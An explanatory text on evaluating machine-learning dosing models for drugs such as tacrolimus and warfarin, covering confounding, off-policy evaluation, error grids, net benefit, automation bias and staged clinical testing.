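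The accuracy figures are weak evidence too. The children had almost three events each on average, so most of the 12 test events probably came from children who also had events in the training set. The random forest's R² of 0.93 also looks wrong. On a shared test set, R² can be calculated from a model's root-mean-square error and the variance of the target doses. The figures for the other seven models all give about the same variance, and with that variance the random forest's R² would be 0.81.

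One of the 13 inputs was the ratio of the target concentration to the measured one. If concentration is proportional to dose, the optimized dose is the given dose times this ratio. For example, if a child received 60 mg and had a measured concentration of 8 mg/L against a target of 10 mg/L, the ratio is 1.25 and the optimized dose is 75 mg. The inputs also included the infusion rate and the time since the infusion began, which carry information about the given dose. A model could use these inputs to closely estimate the optimized dose, but the measured concentration is not available before the first dose.

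Frasca and colleagues state that the ratio was only an exploratory input during training, with no role in optimizing the dose, and that they did not use infusion rate or time for predictions before a dose. But a model trained with an input normally needs it to make predictions, so the reported errors may not apply to a model without it. The ratio is not among the five most influential inputs they list for any model, which supports their account. However, three of those lists include age, which is not one of the 13 inputs, so the lists are hard to rely on. Retraining the models without the ratio, the rate and the time would show how accurate they are without those inputs. The ratio would be a fair input for adjusting a later dose, but a model used for that should at least beat the one-line calculation above.

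Frasca and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and the doses strictly exploratory. They warn that the uneven spread of kidney function among so few children may have biased the models, and they want external validation. Their conclusion that such models "outperform traditional dosing strategies" is much stronger than simulated concentrations can support.

### Predicting the next day's tacrolimus level

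A model that predicts a drug level can be checked against a later blood test, so no one has to define the right dose in advance. Park and colleagues used stratified ten-fold cross-validation to test models that predict the next day's tacrolimus level. The MLP had an R² of 0.60 and an average error of 1.05 ng/mL. Combining it with three tree-based models gave 0.63 and 1.02 ng/mL. The paper does not describe keeping each patient's records in the same fold, so the models may be less accurate for new patients.

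The therapeutic range for tacrolimus is narrow, from 6 to 10 ng/mL, and the combined model's root-mean-square error was 1.3 ng/mL. If its errors are roughly normal, a patient with a predicted level of 9 has about a 22% chance of a level above 10. The previous day's level and dose were the most influential inputs, but the published comparison omits the simplest forecast, that tomorrow's level will equal today's, so it is unclear how much the network adds.

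To choose a dose with such a model, a doctor would enter several possible doses and pick the one with the best predicted level. Cross-validation did not test this use, because every held-out level followed the dose the patient actually received. This matters because in one of the tree-based models, a higher cumulative dose went with a lower predicted level, although giving more tacrolimus does not lower the level. Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between patients and to dose adjustments during long hospital stays, and they describe such patterns as associations, not causes.

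### The dose nobody observed

The argument that accuracy on past records cannot show which dose is best has four premises.

1. Each patient received one dose at a time, and the records show only what followed that dose.
2. What would have followed a different dose is missing for every patient, including those held out in cross-validation.
3. Doctors chose doses for reasons that also affect the outcome, so sicker patients received different doses from healthier ones.
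4. A model can predict well at the given doses by learning which patients received which dose, without learning what the dose does.

If all four premises hold, a model can pass cross-validation and still be wrong about every change of dose. Nobody can avoid the first two. A patient may take several doses over the years, but is never in exactly the same condition for any two of them. A randomized trial removes the third premise because it assigns doses by chance.

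The following invented figures show how the third premise can mislead. They count cases of toxicity among 2,000 patients, half of them frail.

| | Standard dose | Reduced dose |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| Other patients | 72 of 900 (8%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| All patients | 112 of 1,000 (11%) | 230 of 1,000 (23%) |

Reducing the dose lowers the risk of toxicity for both frail and non-frail patients. A model without frailty among its inputs would nevertheless predict twice the risk at the reduced dose. It would still predict toxicity better than chance, because a reduced dose is a reliable sign of frailty.

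Successful dose adjustment can completely hide the effect of a dose. Suppose one patient eliminates tacrolimus slowly and reaches 8 ng/mL on 4 mg, while another eliminates it quickly and needs 8 mg to reach the same level. A comparison of these two patients would show no effect of dose. A model based on it would predict that doubling the first patient's dose leaves the level at 8 ng/mL, but the level would rise to about 16 ng/mL.

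The fourth premise can be tested in simulated patients, because researchers can calculate their response to any dose. In *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026) simulated kidney transplant patients on tacrolimus and used several models to predict each patient's total exposure to the drug (AUC). A published type of neural network, trained on single visits, had a median error of 11.9% at the dose the patient received. At a different dose, its error was 60.4%, because its predictions changed with dose only about a quarter as much as they should have.

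In another simulation, Maurel and colleagues gave the higher dose mainly to patients who eliminated the drug quickly, as doctors tend to do. One existing model's median error under new dosing schedules rose from 14.4% to 32.4%, while its fit to the schedule used in training barely changed.

Some researchers still judge dose-comparison models by their accuracy at the doses patients received. *A hierarchical clinical fusion transformer model for personalized opioid treatment* describes a network that ranks alternative opioid prescriptions for patients leaving hospital after surgery by their predicted risk of four bad outcomes. In 157,853 patients with diabetes, its AUCs, which measure how well it ranks patients by risk, were between 0.71 and 0.92. These figures do not show that switching a patient to the top-ranked prescription would lower the risk.

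### What drug monitoring and pharmacokinetic models add

A pharmacologist might object that this argument is too pessimistic about drugs like tacrolimus, because doctors measure the drug's level in the blood and correct the dose. Later doses in the records should therefore be better than first guesses, and most of the levels in Park and colleagues' data were in or near the therapeutic range. Patients also receive different doses over time, which provides some direct evidence of how each patient responds. Pharmacologists also know a lot about how a dose affects the blood level. Their pharmacokinetic models use equations to describe how the body absorbs, distributes and eliminates a drug, and doctors can fit such a model to one patient from a few blood samples.

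The simulations by Maurel and colleagues support much of this objection. The table gives median errors in predicted exposure. The pharmacokinetic models used Bayesian estimation, which combines a patient's own samples with what is typical of the population.

| Method | Error at the current dose | Error at another dose |
|---|---|---|
| Published network, trained on single visits | 11.9% | 60.4% |
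| Same network, trained on patients seen at two doses | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| New network, trained on patients seen at two doses | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| Pharmacokinetic model with the correct equations | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| Pharmacokinetic model with the wrong elimination equation | 8.7% | 29.5% |

Seeing the same patients at two doses removed most of the network's error, and the correct equations did better still. But the model with the wrong equation was almost as accurate at the current dose, so its good fit there gave no warning. It assumed that the body eliminates a drug in proportion to its level, in which case doubling the dose doubles the level. In the simulated patients, elimination was saturable, meaning that it approaches a maximum rate. The steady level $C$ for a constant daily dose $R$ is then

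$$C = \frac{K_m R}{V_{\max}-R},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the maximum rate and $K_m$ is the level at which elimination runs at half that rate. With a maximum of 10 mg a day, doubling the dose from 2.5 to 5 mg triples the level.

Maurel and colleagues could measure errors at another dose only in simulation. Their closest real-world test was predicting exposure at the next visit for 32 transplant patients. The new network had a median error of 21.1%, compared with 24.5% for Bayesian estimation and 23.4% for assuming that exposure would not change. They call the differences modest and uncertain. The patients' blood counts and steroid doses also changed between visits, so the test does not separate the effect of the tacrolimus dose from recovery after surgery. The network was also overconfident in simulation, where its 95% intervals contained the true exposure at another dose for only 46% of patients.

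Monitoring and pharmacokinetic models can help estimate the drug level a dose will produce, provided that the equations are right or the training data include patients at several doses, but they do not show which level is best for a patient. Park and colleagues point out that tacrolimus can damage the kidneys even at therapeutic levels.

### When acting on an accurate prediction harms patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can predict outcomes well and still cause harm when doctors act on its predictions. In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It uses a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with better predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours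 respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit. Here is a possible result, with invented numbers.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accuracy of predicting survival for slow-growing tumours only | 60% | 70% |
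| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's accuracy and AUC both improve. A hospital that monitored only these measures would consider the model a success.

A helpful model, by contrast, can have a low AUC once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose half of a drug's users have a 30% risk of toxicity on the standard dose and the other half have a 5% risk. The model identifies the first half, doctors reduce their dose, and their risk falls to 5%. Everyone now has the same risk, so the model's AUC drops to 0.5, even though it has helped prevent most of the toxicity.

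Checking calibration would reveal a change in both cases. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has not improved treatment decisions, because either doctors treat the same patients as before or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose treatment changed. Their proofs cover a simplified setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

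Self-fulfilling predictions also prevent doctors from discovering their mistakes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors do not offer ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, doctors will not see the improvement in the records, because none of these patients receive it.

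A model trained on past doses can appear to improve if doctors follow its advice, because the doses they give will then match its predictions almost perfectly, whatever their effect on patients. Retraining on the new records would then teach the next model to repeat the old one's advice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to collect data from a group of patients whose treatment the model does not influence.

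### Estimating the effect of a dose from records

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, instead of the outcome under past practice. Such models need data from large trials with detailed patient information, or records that include every important reason for the doctors' choices. Researchers can also emulate a target trial by specifying the randomized trial they would like to run, then selecting and analysing records to imitate it. *Discharge Opioid Dosing and New Opioid Use Disorder After Elective Surgery* does this for opioid doses, using 2012 to 2019 records from an American health system.

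Off-policy evaluation uses records of past treatment to estimate how patients would fare under a new dosing rule. A common version keeps only the patients whose given dose happens to match the new rule, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive that dose:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbb{1}[A_i=d(X_i)]}{e(A_i\mid X_i)}\,Y_i.$$

Here $X_i$ is the recorded information about patient $i$, $A_i$ is the dose given, and $d(X_i)$ is the dose under the new rule. $Y_i$ is 1 if the patient had toxicity, and $e$ is the probability that doctors would give that dose to a patient with the same recorded information. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two doses match and 0 otherwise.

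In the example with 2,000 patients, only 10% of frail patients received the standard dose, so each of those who did counts ten times. The estimated toxicity rate if everyone received the standard dose is (40/0.1 + 72/0.9)/2,000 = 24%. If everyone received the reduced dose, it is 15%. The simple comparison gave 11% for the standard dose and 23% for the reduced dose, which made the reduced dose look more dangerous.

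This correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. If nobody had recorded frailty, every patient would have the same weight and the estimates would again be 11% and 23%. No calculation can prove that the records are complete, and doctors often don't record their impression that a patient looks frail. The term "dose" must also refer to the same thing in the records as in future use. If some patients skipped tablets, the estimate measures the effect of prescribing a dose rather than taking it.

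Every kind of patient must also have had a real chance of receiving each dose being compared. If doctors had never given frail patients the standard dose, the records could not show its effect on them. Small studies come close to this situation. Among 100 patients in the same proportions, only five frail patients would have received the standard dose, and two of them would have had toxicity. One more case of toxicity among those five would raise the estimated toxicity rate for the standard dose from 24% to 34%.

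## Weighing each error by the harm it does

Suppose the hospital in the running example knew the right dose for each of its 100 patients, and the recorded classes were all correct. The network would still make 10 errors, and that count doesn't show how much harm they would do. Too high a dose of one drug might destroy a patient's kidneys, while an unnecessary reduction only slows recovery. If the drug is an antibiotic for a severe infection, too low a dose could be the deadlier error.

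Harm analysis means working out which errors a model makes, whom they affect, how much harm each does and what would prevent that harm. It has five steps.

1. List the errors, including faulty inputs as well as wrong classes.
2. Trace each error to what the patient receives: which dose, and for how long.
3. Rate how severe the result would be and how likely it is.
4. Find out who would catch the error, and whether they would catch it in time.
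5. Set a limit that prevents the error, or a fallback for when it happens.

For the running example, the result might look like this. The severities and safeguards are invented.

| Error | What the patient receives | Severity | Frequency | Who could catch it | Limit or fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed need for a reduced dose | Too much of the drug | Serious | 8 in 100 | Laboratory, on day three | Blood test for everyone, whatever the model's answer |
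| Needless reduction | Too little of the drug | Moderate | 2 in 100 | Doctor, if the patient does not improve | Review after a week |
| Kidney test in the wrong unit | Standard dose despite failing kidneys | Serious | Unknown | Pharmacist | Software rejects implausible values |

Cross-validation supplies the frequencies in the first two rows but not the third, because a single hospital's records probably all use the same unit.

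The fourth step can matter as much as the model. Of 1,000 similar patients, 200 would need a reduced dose, and the network, with a sensitivity of 60%, would miss 80 of them. If the blood test on day three caught three-quarters of those 80 before any harm, 20 would remain. Without the test, the network would need a sensitivity of 90% to miss only 20.

### A warfarin network that failed the low-dose patients

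A good overall figure can hide the most dangerous errors, as it did for the network in *Warfarin maintenance dose prediction for Chinese after heart valve replacement* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2021). Too much warfarin causes bleeding, too little lets clots form, and the daily dose patients need can differ 20-fold. Doctors adjust the dose using the international normalized ratio (INR), a blood test in which a higher number means slower clotting. The network's target was the dose at which a patient's INR had settled between 1.5 and 2.5, which is a better target than the dose a doctor first prescribes.

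The data came from 45 hospitals and included 19,060 eligible patients. Ma and colleagues trained a network with eight inputs and five hidden units on 15,248 of them and set aside the 1,906 most recent patients for testing. They called a prediction "ideal" if it was within 20% of the patient's actual dose. Because few patients need a low dose, they trained a second network on 1,213 patients from each of three dose ranges. The table shows how many of the test patients had an ideal prediction.

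| Dose the patient needed | Patients | First network | Network trained on equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 1.875 mg a day) | 291 | 2 (0.7%) | 28 (9.6%) |
| Intermediate | 1,529 | 1,437 (94.0%) | 1,392 (91.0%) |
| High (3.125 mg a day or more) | 86 | 17 (19.8%) | 21 (24.4%) |
| All | 1,906 | 1,456 (76.4%) | 1,441 (75.6%) |

The first network's dose was more than 20% too high for 289 of the 291 low-dose patients, who are the most likely to bleed from an overdose. Using equal groups reduced that number to 262. A fixed dose of 2.5 mg a day, the usual dose in China, would have been at least a third too high for all 291, so the first network was hardly better than no model for these patients.

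Equal groups probably helped so little because the inputs were weak. The strongest, the initial dose, accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the final dose, and each of the others for less than 0.5%. Suppose two patients have identical inputs but need 1.5 mg and 3.5 mg. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 2.5 mg for both, which is too high for one and too low for the other. Weak inputs therefore pull all predictions towards the middle, and having equal numbers of low-dose and high-dose patients leaves the middle roughly where it was. Telling the two patients apart requires better inputs, such as the genes that affect how the body handles warfarin.

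Ma and colleagues argue that their inputs were adequate, because 70.2% of predictions were ideal when a network was trained and tested only on low-dose patients. But a doctor could use that network only for a patient already known to need a low dose, and knowing that would solve most of the problem.

Models with genetic inputs have done better in this group, though often only slightly. In *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms*, all nine algorithms predicted doses within 20% for at least 55% of intermediate-dose patients, but none did so for more than 24% of low-dose patients. *Establishment of a Han Chinese-specific pharmacogenetic-guided warfarin dosing algorithm* compared six formulas and found the same pattern of overestimates below 2 mg a day and underestimates above 4 mg.

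Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Prediction Model of Stable Warfarin Doses in Patients*, report a far better result of 85.7% in the low-dose group. That is 6 of 7 patients, with a 95% Wilson interval of 49% to 97%. Their model is a support vector machine, which can fit curved relationships, and it uses 13 inputs, including two genes. Its R² on the validation patients was 0.98, while ten other models with the same inputs ranged from 0.22 to 0.71. A gap that large is a reason to check for leakage, and the model has not been externally validated. Guo and colleagues also give the 2021 study's 70.2% as that network's result in the low-dose group, where it was actually 9.6%.

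Both studies excluded patients who had bleeding or clots during treatment. The data therefore leave out the people whom a wrong dose harmed most, and neither study can show how its model would have dosed them.

### Too few patients to see the pattern

Ma and colleagues had 291 low-dose patients in their test group, so the failure was obvious once they split the results by dose. Even a small study would show a failure that large. With 15 low-dose patients, every prediction would probably have been wrong.

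Smaller differences are much harder to detect. If the running example included ten patients over 80 and the network was right about all of them, its true error rate for that age group could still be as high as 28%. Suppose the network's error rate is 10% overall but 20% in this group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 85 patients from the group. If the group makes up a tenth of all patients, the study would need about 850 patients in total.

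An analyst who tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false finding, even if the network works equally well for everyone. It is better to name in advance a few groups for which an error would be especially harmful, such as patients with poor kidney function, and to report their counts even when the intervals are wide.

Groups defined by the outcome need a different safeguard from groups defined by an input. A hospital can tell doctors not to use a model for patients over 80, whose age is known, but it cannot do the same for low-dose patients and the warfarin network because nobody yet knows who those patients are. The safeguard, such as an early INR test, therefore has to apply to everyone. The low-dose group can also change in size. It made up 8% of the training group in the 2021 study but 15% of the most recent patients.

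### What "within 20% of the actual dose" leaves out

Many warfarin studies use the 20% rule. *A simple formula for predicting the warfarin dose in atrial fibrillation*, for example, calls a dose within that range "appropriate". *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* found that other studies used 5% or 15% instead, so the percentages they report are not comparable.

The rule makes some sense, because an extra milligram matters more to a patient who needs 2 mg than to one who needs 8 mg, and a percentage reflects this. But the rule treats overdoses and underdoses alike, so it can favour the wrong dosing method. *Optimal Strategies to Select Warfarin Dose for Thai Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* compared two formulas against fixed doses, and the table shows one of those formulas.

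| Method | Within 20% | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 36.7% | 18.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 mg for everyone | 38.8% | 43.9% | 17.3% |
| 5 mg for everyone | 10.9% | 87.6% | 1.1% |

Giving everyone 3 mg does slightly better than the formula by the 20% rule, but it would overdose more than twice as many patients. If an overdose is even 1.1 times as harmful as an underdose, the formula does less harm in total.

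That calculation still counts every overdose as equally bad, because under the rule a dose 21% too high and a dose three times the correct one each count as one failure. The rule also doesn't account for the doses that doctors can prescribe. If they adjust warfarin in steps of 0.5 mg, neither neighbouring dose passes for a patient who needs 1.5 mg, since 1 mg and 2 mg are both 33% off. For a patient who needs 6 mg, every dose from 5 to 7 mg passes.

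### Error grids

An error grid is a chart that sorts errors by their likely consequences. It has the true value on one axis and the measured or predicted value on the other, and is divided into zones of increasing danger. Clarke and colleagues published the best-known one in 1987 for blood glucose meters, which people with diabetes use to decide how much insulin to take. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes its five zones. The table adds an example of each, in milligrams per decilitre.

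| Zone | Meaning | True level | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within 20% of the true level | 100 | 115 |
| B | More than 20% off, but treatment would still be acceptable | 150 | 190 |
| C | Leads to unnecessary treatment | 130 | 250 |
| D | Hides a dangerously high or low level | 50 | 100 |
| E | Confuses a low level with a high one | 50 | 200 |

The last two readings come from the same patient, whose glucose is dangerously low. A reading of 100 looks normal, so the patient does nothing. A reading of 200 may prompt the patient to take insulin, which lowers the level further. Zone A resembles the warfarin rule, but the grid also sorts the errors outside the 20% limit.

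Later grids rely on surveys of clinicians. For *The surveillance error grid* (2014), 206 diabetes clinicians rated the risk of different errors in four patient scenarios. The developers averaged the ratings for each pair of true and measured values and divided the results into 15 zones. In *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*, Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues describe a simpler five-zone successor, which 89 experts designed for both finger-prick meters and continuous monitors.

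A grid can also show where a model's worst errors occur. *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* reports on a neural network that estimates glucose from light and skin sensors. Zones A and B contained 99.1% of its predictions. The other 0.9% were in zone D, at very low and very high glucose levels, which had few training data. The test split the data by sample instead of by person, so results for new people could be worse.

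Doctors who prescribe warfarin face a similar problem with INR meters. *Use of error grid analysis to evaluate acceptability* (Petersen, Vonmarensdorf and colleagues, 2010) compared two finger-prick meters with a laboratory in 103 patients. The R² was 0.955 for one and 0.93 for the other, but these figures could not show whether doctors could use the readings in place of laboratory results, so the researchers drew a grid with four zones. The direction of the errors matters too. *Novel analysis of clinically relevant diagnostic errors in point-of-care devices* (Shermock, Streiff and Pinto, 2011) found that a meter met the usual quality standards even though its readings were biased towards normal, so doctors could miss patients who needed a new dose.

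A hospital could draw a grid for a dosing model with the dose each patient turned out to need on one axis and the model's dose on the other. It would show clinicians pairs of doses for several kinds of patient, ask them to rate the harm that would probably occur before the next blood test, and average their ratings. Here is an invented grid for a drug with three dose levels, where A means no harm and D means serious harm.

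| Dose the patient needs | Model: low | Model: standard | Model: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | C | D |
| Standard | B | A | C |
| High | C | B | A |

The grid is asymmetric because overdoses of this drug are worse than underdoses. The clinicians should finish it before they see the model's results, or they may place the borders so that the model's errors count as less harmful.

Hospitals with a written dosing protocol can measure the error in dose steps instead. In *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020*, Lyon describes a grid that uses the hospital's own protocol to translate each glucose error into an insulin dosing error.

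Every grid depends on the opinions of the clinicians who rated it and the patients they had in mind. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* points out that nobody has developed a grid specifically for newborns, so the existing grids may not reflect the accuracy newborns need. A dosing grid for average adults could also be misleading for frail patients.

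### Net benefit

When a model chooses between only two doses, a single ratio can express the difference in harm. Suppose a missed patient is $r$ times as bad as a needless reduction. For a patient whose probability of needing the reduced dose is $p$, reducing it is the better choice if $p \times r$ is greater than $1-p$. The break-even probability, or threshold, is therefore

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

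If a miss is four times as bad as an unnecessary dose reduction, doctors should reduce the dose for anyone with a probability above 20%. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the threshold also expresses how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive, in this case four. Using 20% as the model's cut-off makes sense only if its probabilities are well calibrated around that value.

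Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by their relative harm, per patient:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{TP - FP/r}{N}.$$

Model A is the network in the running example. It is 90% accurate, detects 12 patients and raises 2 false alarms. Model B is 84% accurate, detects 18 patients and raises 14 false alarms. The two could be the same network with different cut-offs. The table gives the net benefit per 100 patients for both models and for a policy of reducing everyone's dose. Reducing nobody's dose always has a net benefit of zero.

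| A miss is worse by a factor of | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Reduce every dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.0 | 4.0 | −60.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 11.0 | 11.0 | −20.0 |
| 5 | 17% | 11.6 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 11.8 | 16.6 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2% | 12.0 | 17.7 | 18.4 |

Model B detects 6 more patients than model A but raises 12 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than twice as harmful as a needless dose reduction. If a miss is more than about 10 times as harmful, reducing every patient's dose without a model is better than using model A. For model B, that threshold is 33 times.

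*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows how to find these limits from two percentages. Using a model is better than treating nobody if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the event rate among the other patients is below it. Model A flags 14 patients, of whom 12 (86%) need the reduced dose. Of the 86 patients it does not flag, 8 (9.3%) need it. Model A is therefore better than both alternatives at thresholds between 9.3% and 86%.

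A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. The analyst normally reclassifies the patients at each threshold, using it as the cut-off. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) gives a typical example for a model that detects a malformed heart valve. The model had a higher net benefit than treating nobody at every threshold examined, but below about 23% its net benefit was slightly lower than that of treating everyone, because the condition was common in the study.

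Net benefit is calculated from patient counts, so it is subject to their sampling error. At a ratio of 5, model B's advantage is 3.6 per 100 patients. If model B flags everyone that model A flags, plus 18 others, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5, even before allowing for the overlap between training sets in cross-validation. Model B has the higher net benefit in these data, but the order could reverse in another 100 patients.

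### Who sets the ratio, and for whom

Nobody can measure $r$ in a laboratory. A surgeon who has seen patients bleed to death may choose 50, while a doctor who has seen more clots may choose 2. Critics can reasonably say that net benefit presents a value judgement as a calculation.

But accuracy contains a value judgement too, because it sets the ratio at 1 by default. A hospital also does not need an exact ratio. In the running example, model B is best at any ratio between 2 and 33, so the surgeon and the doctor would disagree only because one of them uses a ratio of 50, which is outside that range. Flores and colleagues show that ranking models by net benefit at one ratio is equivalent to ranking them by their total harm-weighted errors. For cases where people disagree about the ratio, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging performance over the thresholds that matter in practice, for example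 5% to 20%, instead of over all possible thresholds as the Brier score does. Doctors and patients should agree on the range before they see the results, since otherwise the developer can pick a range that favours the model.

A harder objection is that the ratio differs between patients. Suppose 6 of the 20 patients who need a reduced dose are frail, and missing one of them is as bad as ten needless reductions, while missing any of the other 14 is only as bad as one. The average ratio is 3.7, which favours model B. But suppose both models miss 2 frail patients, and model A also misses 6 of the others. With its 2 needless reductions, model A does as much harm as 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 needless reductions. Model B makes 14 needless reductions, so its total is 20 + 14 = 34. Using the average ratio leads to the wrong choice because the extra patients model B detects are all ones for whom a miss matters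 little.

The usual reply is to calculate net benefit separately for each group, with its own threshold, or to show doctors the probability and let them choose a threshold with the patient. Both are sensible, but six frail patients are far too few to estimate net benefit for that group, and a small study cannot provide good probabilities for individual patients. With 100 patients, the hospital can at least check whether its choice of model changes under several plausible sets of harms.

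### Whether doctors catch the errors

Calculating net benefit means assuming that doctors follow the model. If they ignored three in ten of its flags at random, true and false positives would both fall by 30%, and so would the net benefit. Harm analysts often assume instead that a doctor will notice a bad recommendation and ignore it. Recent experiments suggest that doctors follow some bad recommendations and ignore others.

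*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with drug doses. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors chose how much fluid and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure to give patients with sepsis. They then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system, and said whether they would stop the system from giving that dose automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

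If those rates held for a system with 5% unsafe recommendations, doctors would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe doses in every 1,000 recommendations, along with 276 safe ones. The real detection rate could well be lower, because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The warfarin network's typical error would be much harder to spot, because a prediction near 2.5 mg for a patient who needs 1.5 mg looks like an ordinary dose.

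Other experiments found much more reliance on wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and says its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. By contrast, the same paper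 cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

Experience does not completely solve the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports that more experienced participants relied less on the AI but may also disregard accurate advice. Time pressure made participants stick more closely to the AI's suggestion. Explanations may not help much either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour after seeing AI advice alone and 85 ml an hour when the advice came with an explanation.

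A model that abstains when it is unsure can still change doctors' behaviour. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to make treatment decisions for written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Where the model was wrong, its advice reduced the accuracy of those decisions from 62% to 50%. Replacing the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who saw the message left more patients untreated than when they worked without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. For breathing failure, undertreatment may be the more harmful error. If the dosing network abstained on patients it was unsure about, the hospital could not assume that doctors would dose them as they do now.

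## Testing a dosing model on patients, from silent running to randomised trials

Even after the hospital's network has passed every check that old records allow, nobody knows whether it works on live data, what doctors will do with its advice, or whether patients will be better off. Researchers usually take up these questions in order of increasing risk to patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out the sequence for heart-rhythm drugs: internal and external validation, a silent run, a small study with doctors, a randomized trial and then continuing surveillance.

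### Silent running

In a silent run, the finished model makes predictions for current patients, but doctors do not see the predictions. Staff store them and later compare them with what happened. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted on admission how long each hospital stay would last, covering 1,052 stays.

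Cross-validation uses a completed dataset in which every result is already recorded, but on a ward, the kidney test result may arrive after the doctor has chosen the first dose. A silent run shows how often inputs are missing or late, and it can reveal predictors recorded only after the decision. It also shows how often patients are unlike any in the model's training data.

A hospital that starts 100 patients a year on the drug would see about 50 in six months. A fault that affects one patient in 20 has a 92% chance of occurring at least once among those 50. But only about ten of them would need a reduced dose, which is far too few to measure sensitivity again.

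*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare and great variation in how researchers report them. Saying that a model passed a silent trial can therefore mean very little unless the hospital decided beforehand which results would stop the project. Even a good silent run can't show whether using the model's doses would help patients, because doctors still choose every dose without it.

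### Supervised use by a few doctors

Next, a few doctors see the recommendations for real patients but keep the final decision, with a pharmacist checking each dose. This stage adds information on how often doctors follow the model, whether they are right when they overrule it, and what they do when it abstains. The earlier experiments on automation bias used simulated wards and written cases, where a wrong answer harmed nobody.

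In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) built a check of this kind into a trial of an insulin app. Whenever the app's changes to a patient's insulin settings added up to more than 30%, a member of the clinical team had to approve them. This happened 50 times, and the team approved every change unaltered. The changes may all have been sound, or the review may have become a formality. A hospital could find out by including a few deliberately wrong recommendations in a simulation of the task.

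This stage reveals common problems but provides little evidence about rare ones. If none of the first 30 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be nearly 10%.

### Why the comparison has to be randomized

Further testing is still needed after comparing the model's patients with everyone else. *AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for warfarin software built around a neural network. Patients using the software spent a median of 81% of the time within their target INR range, compared with 49% for patients under ordinary care.

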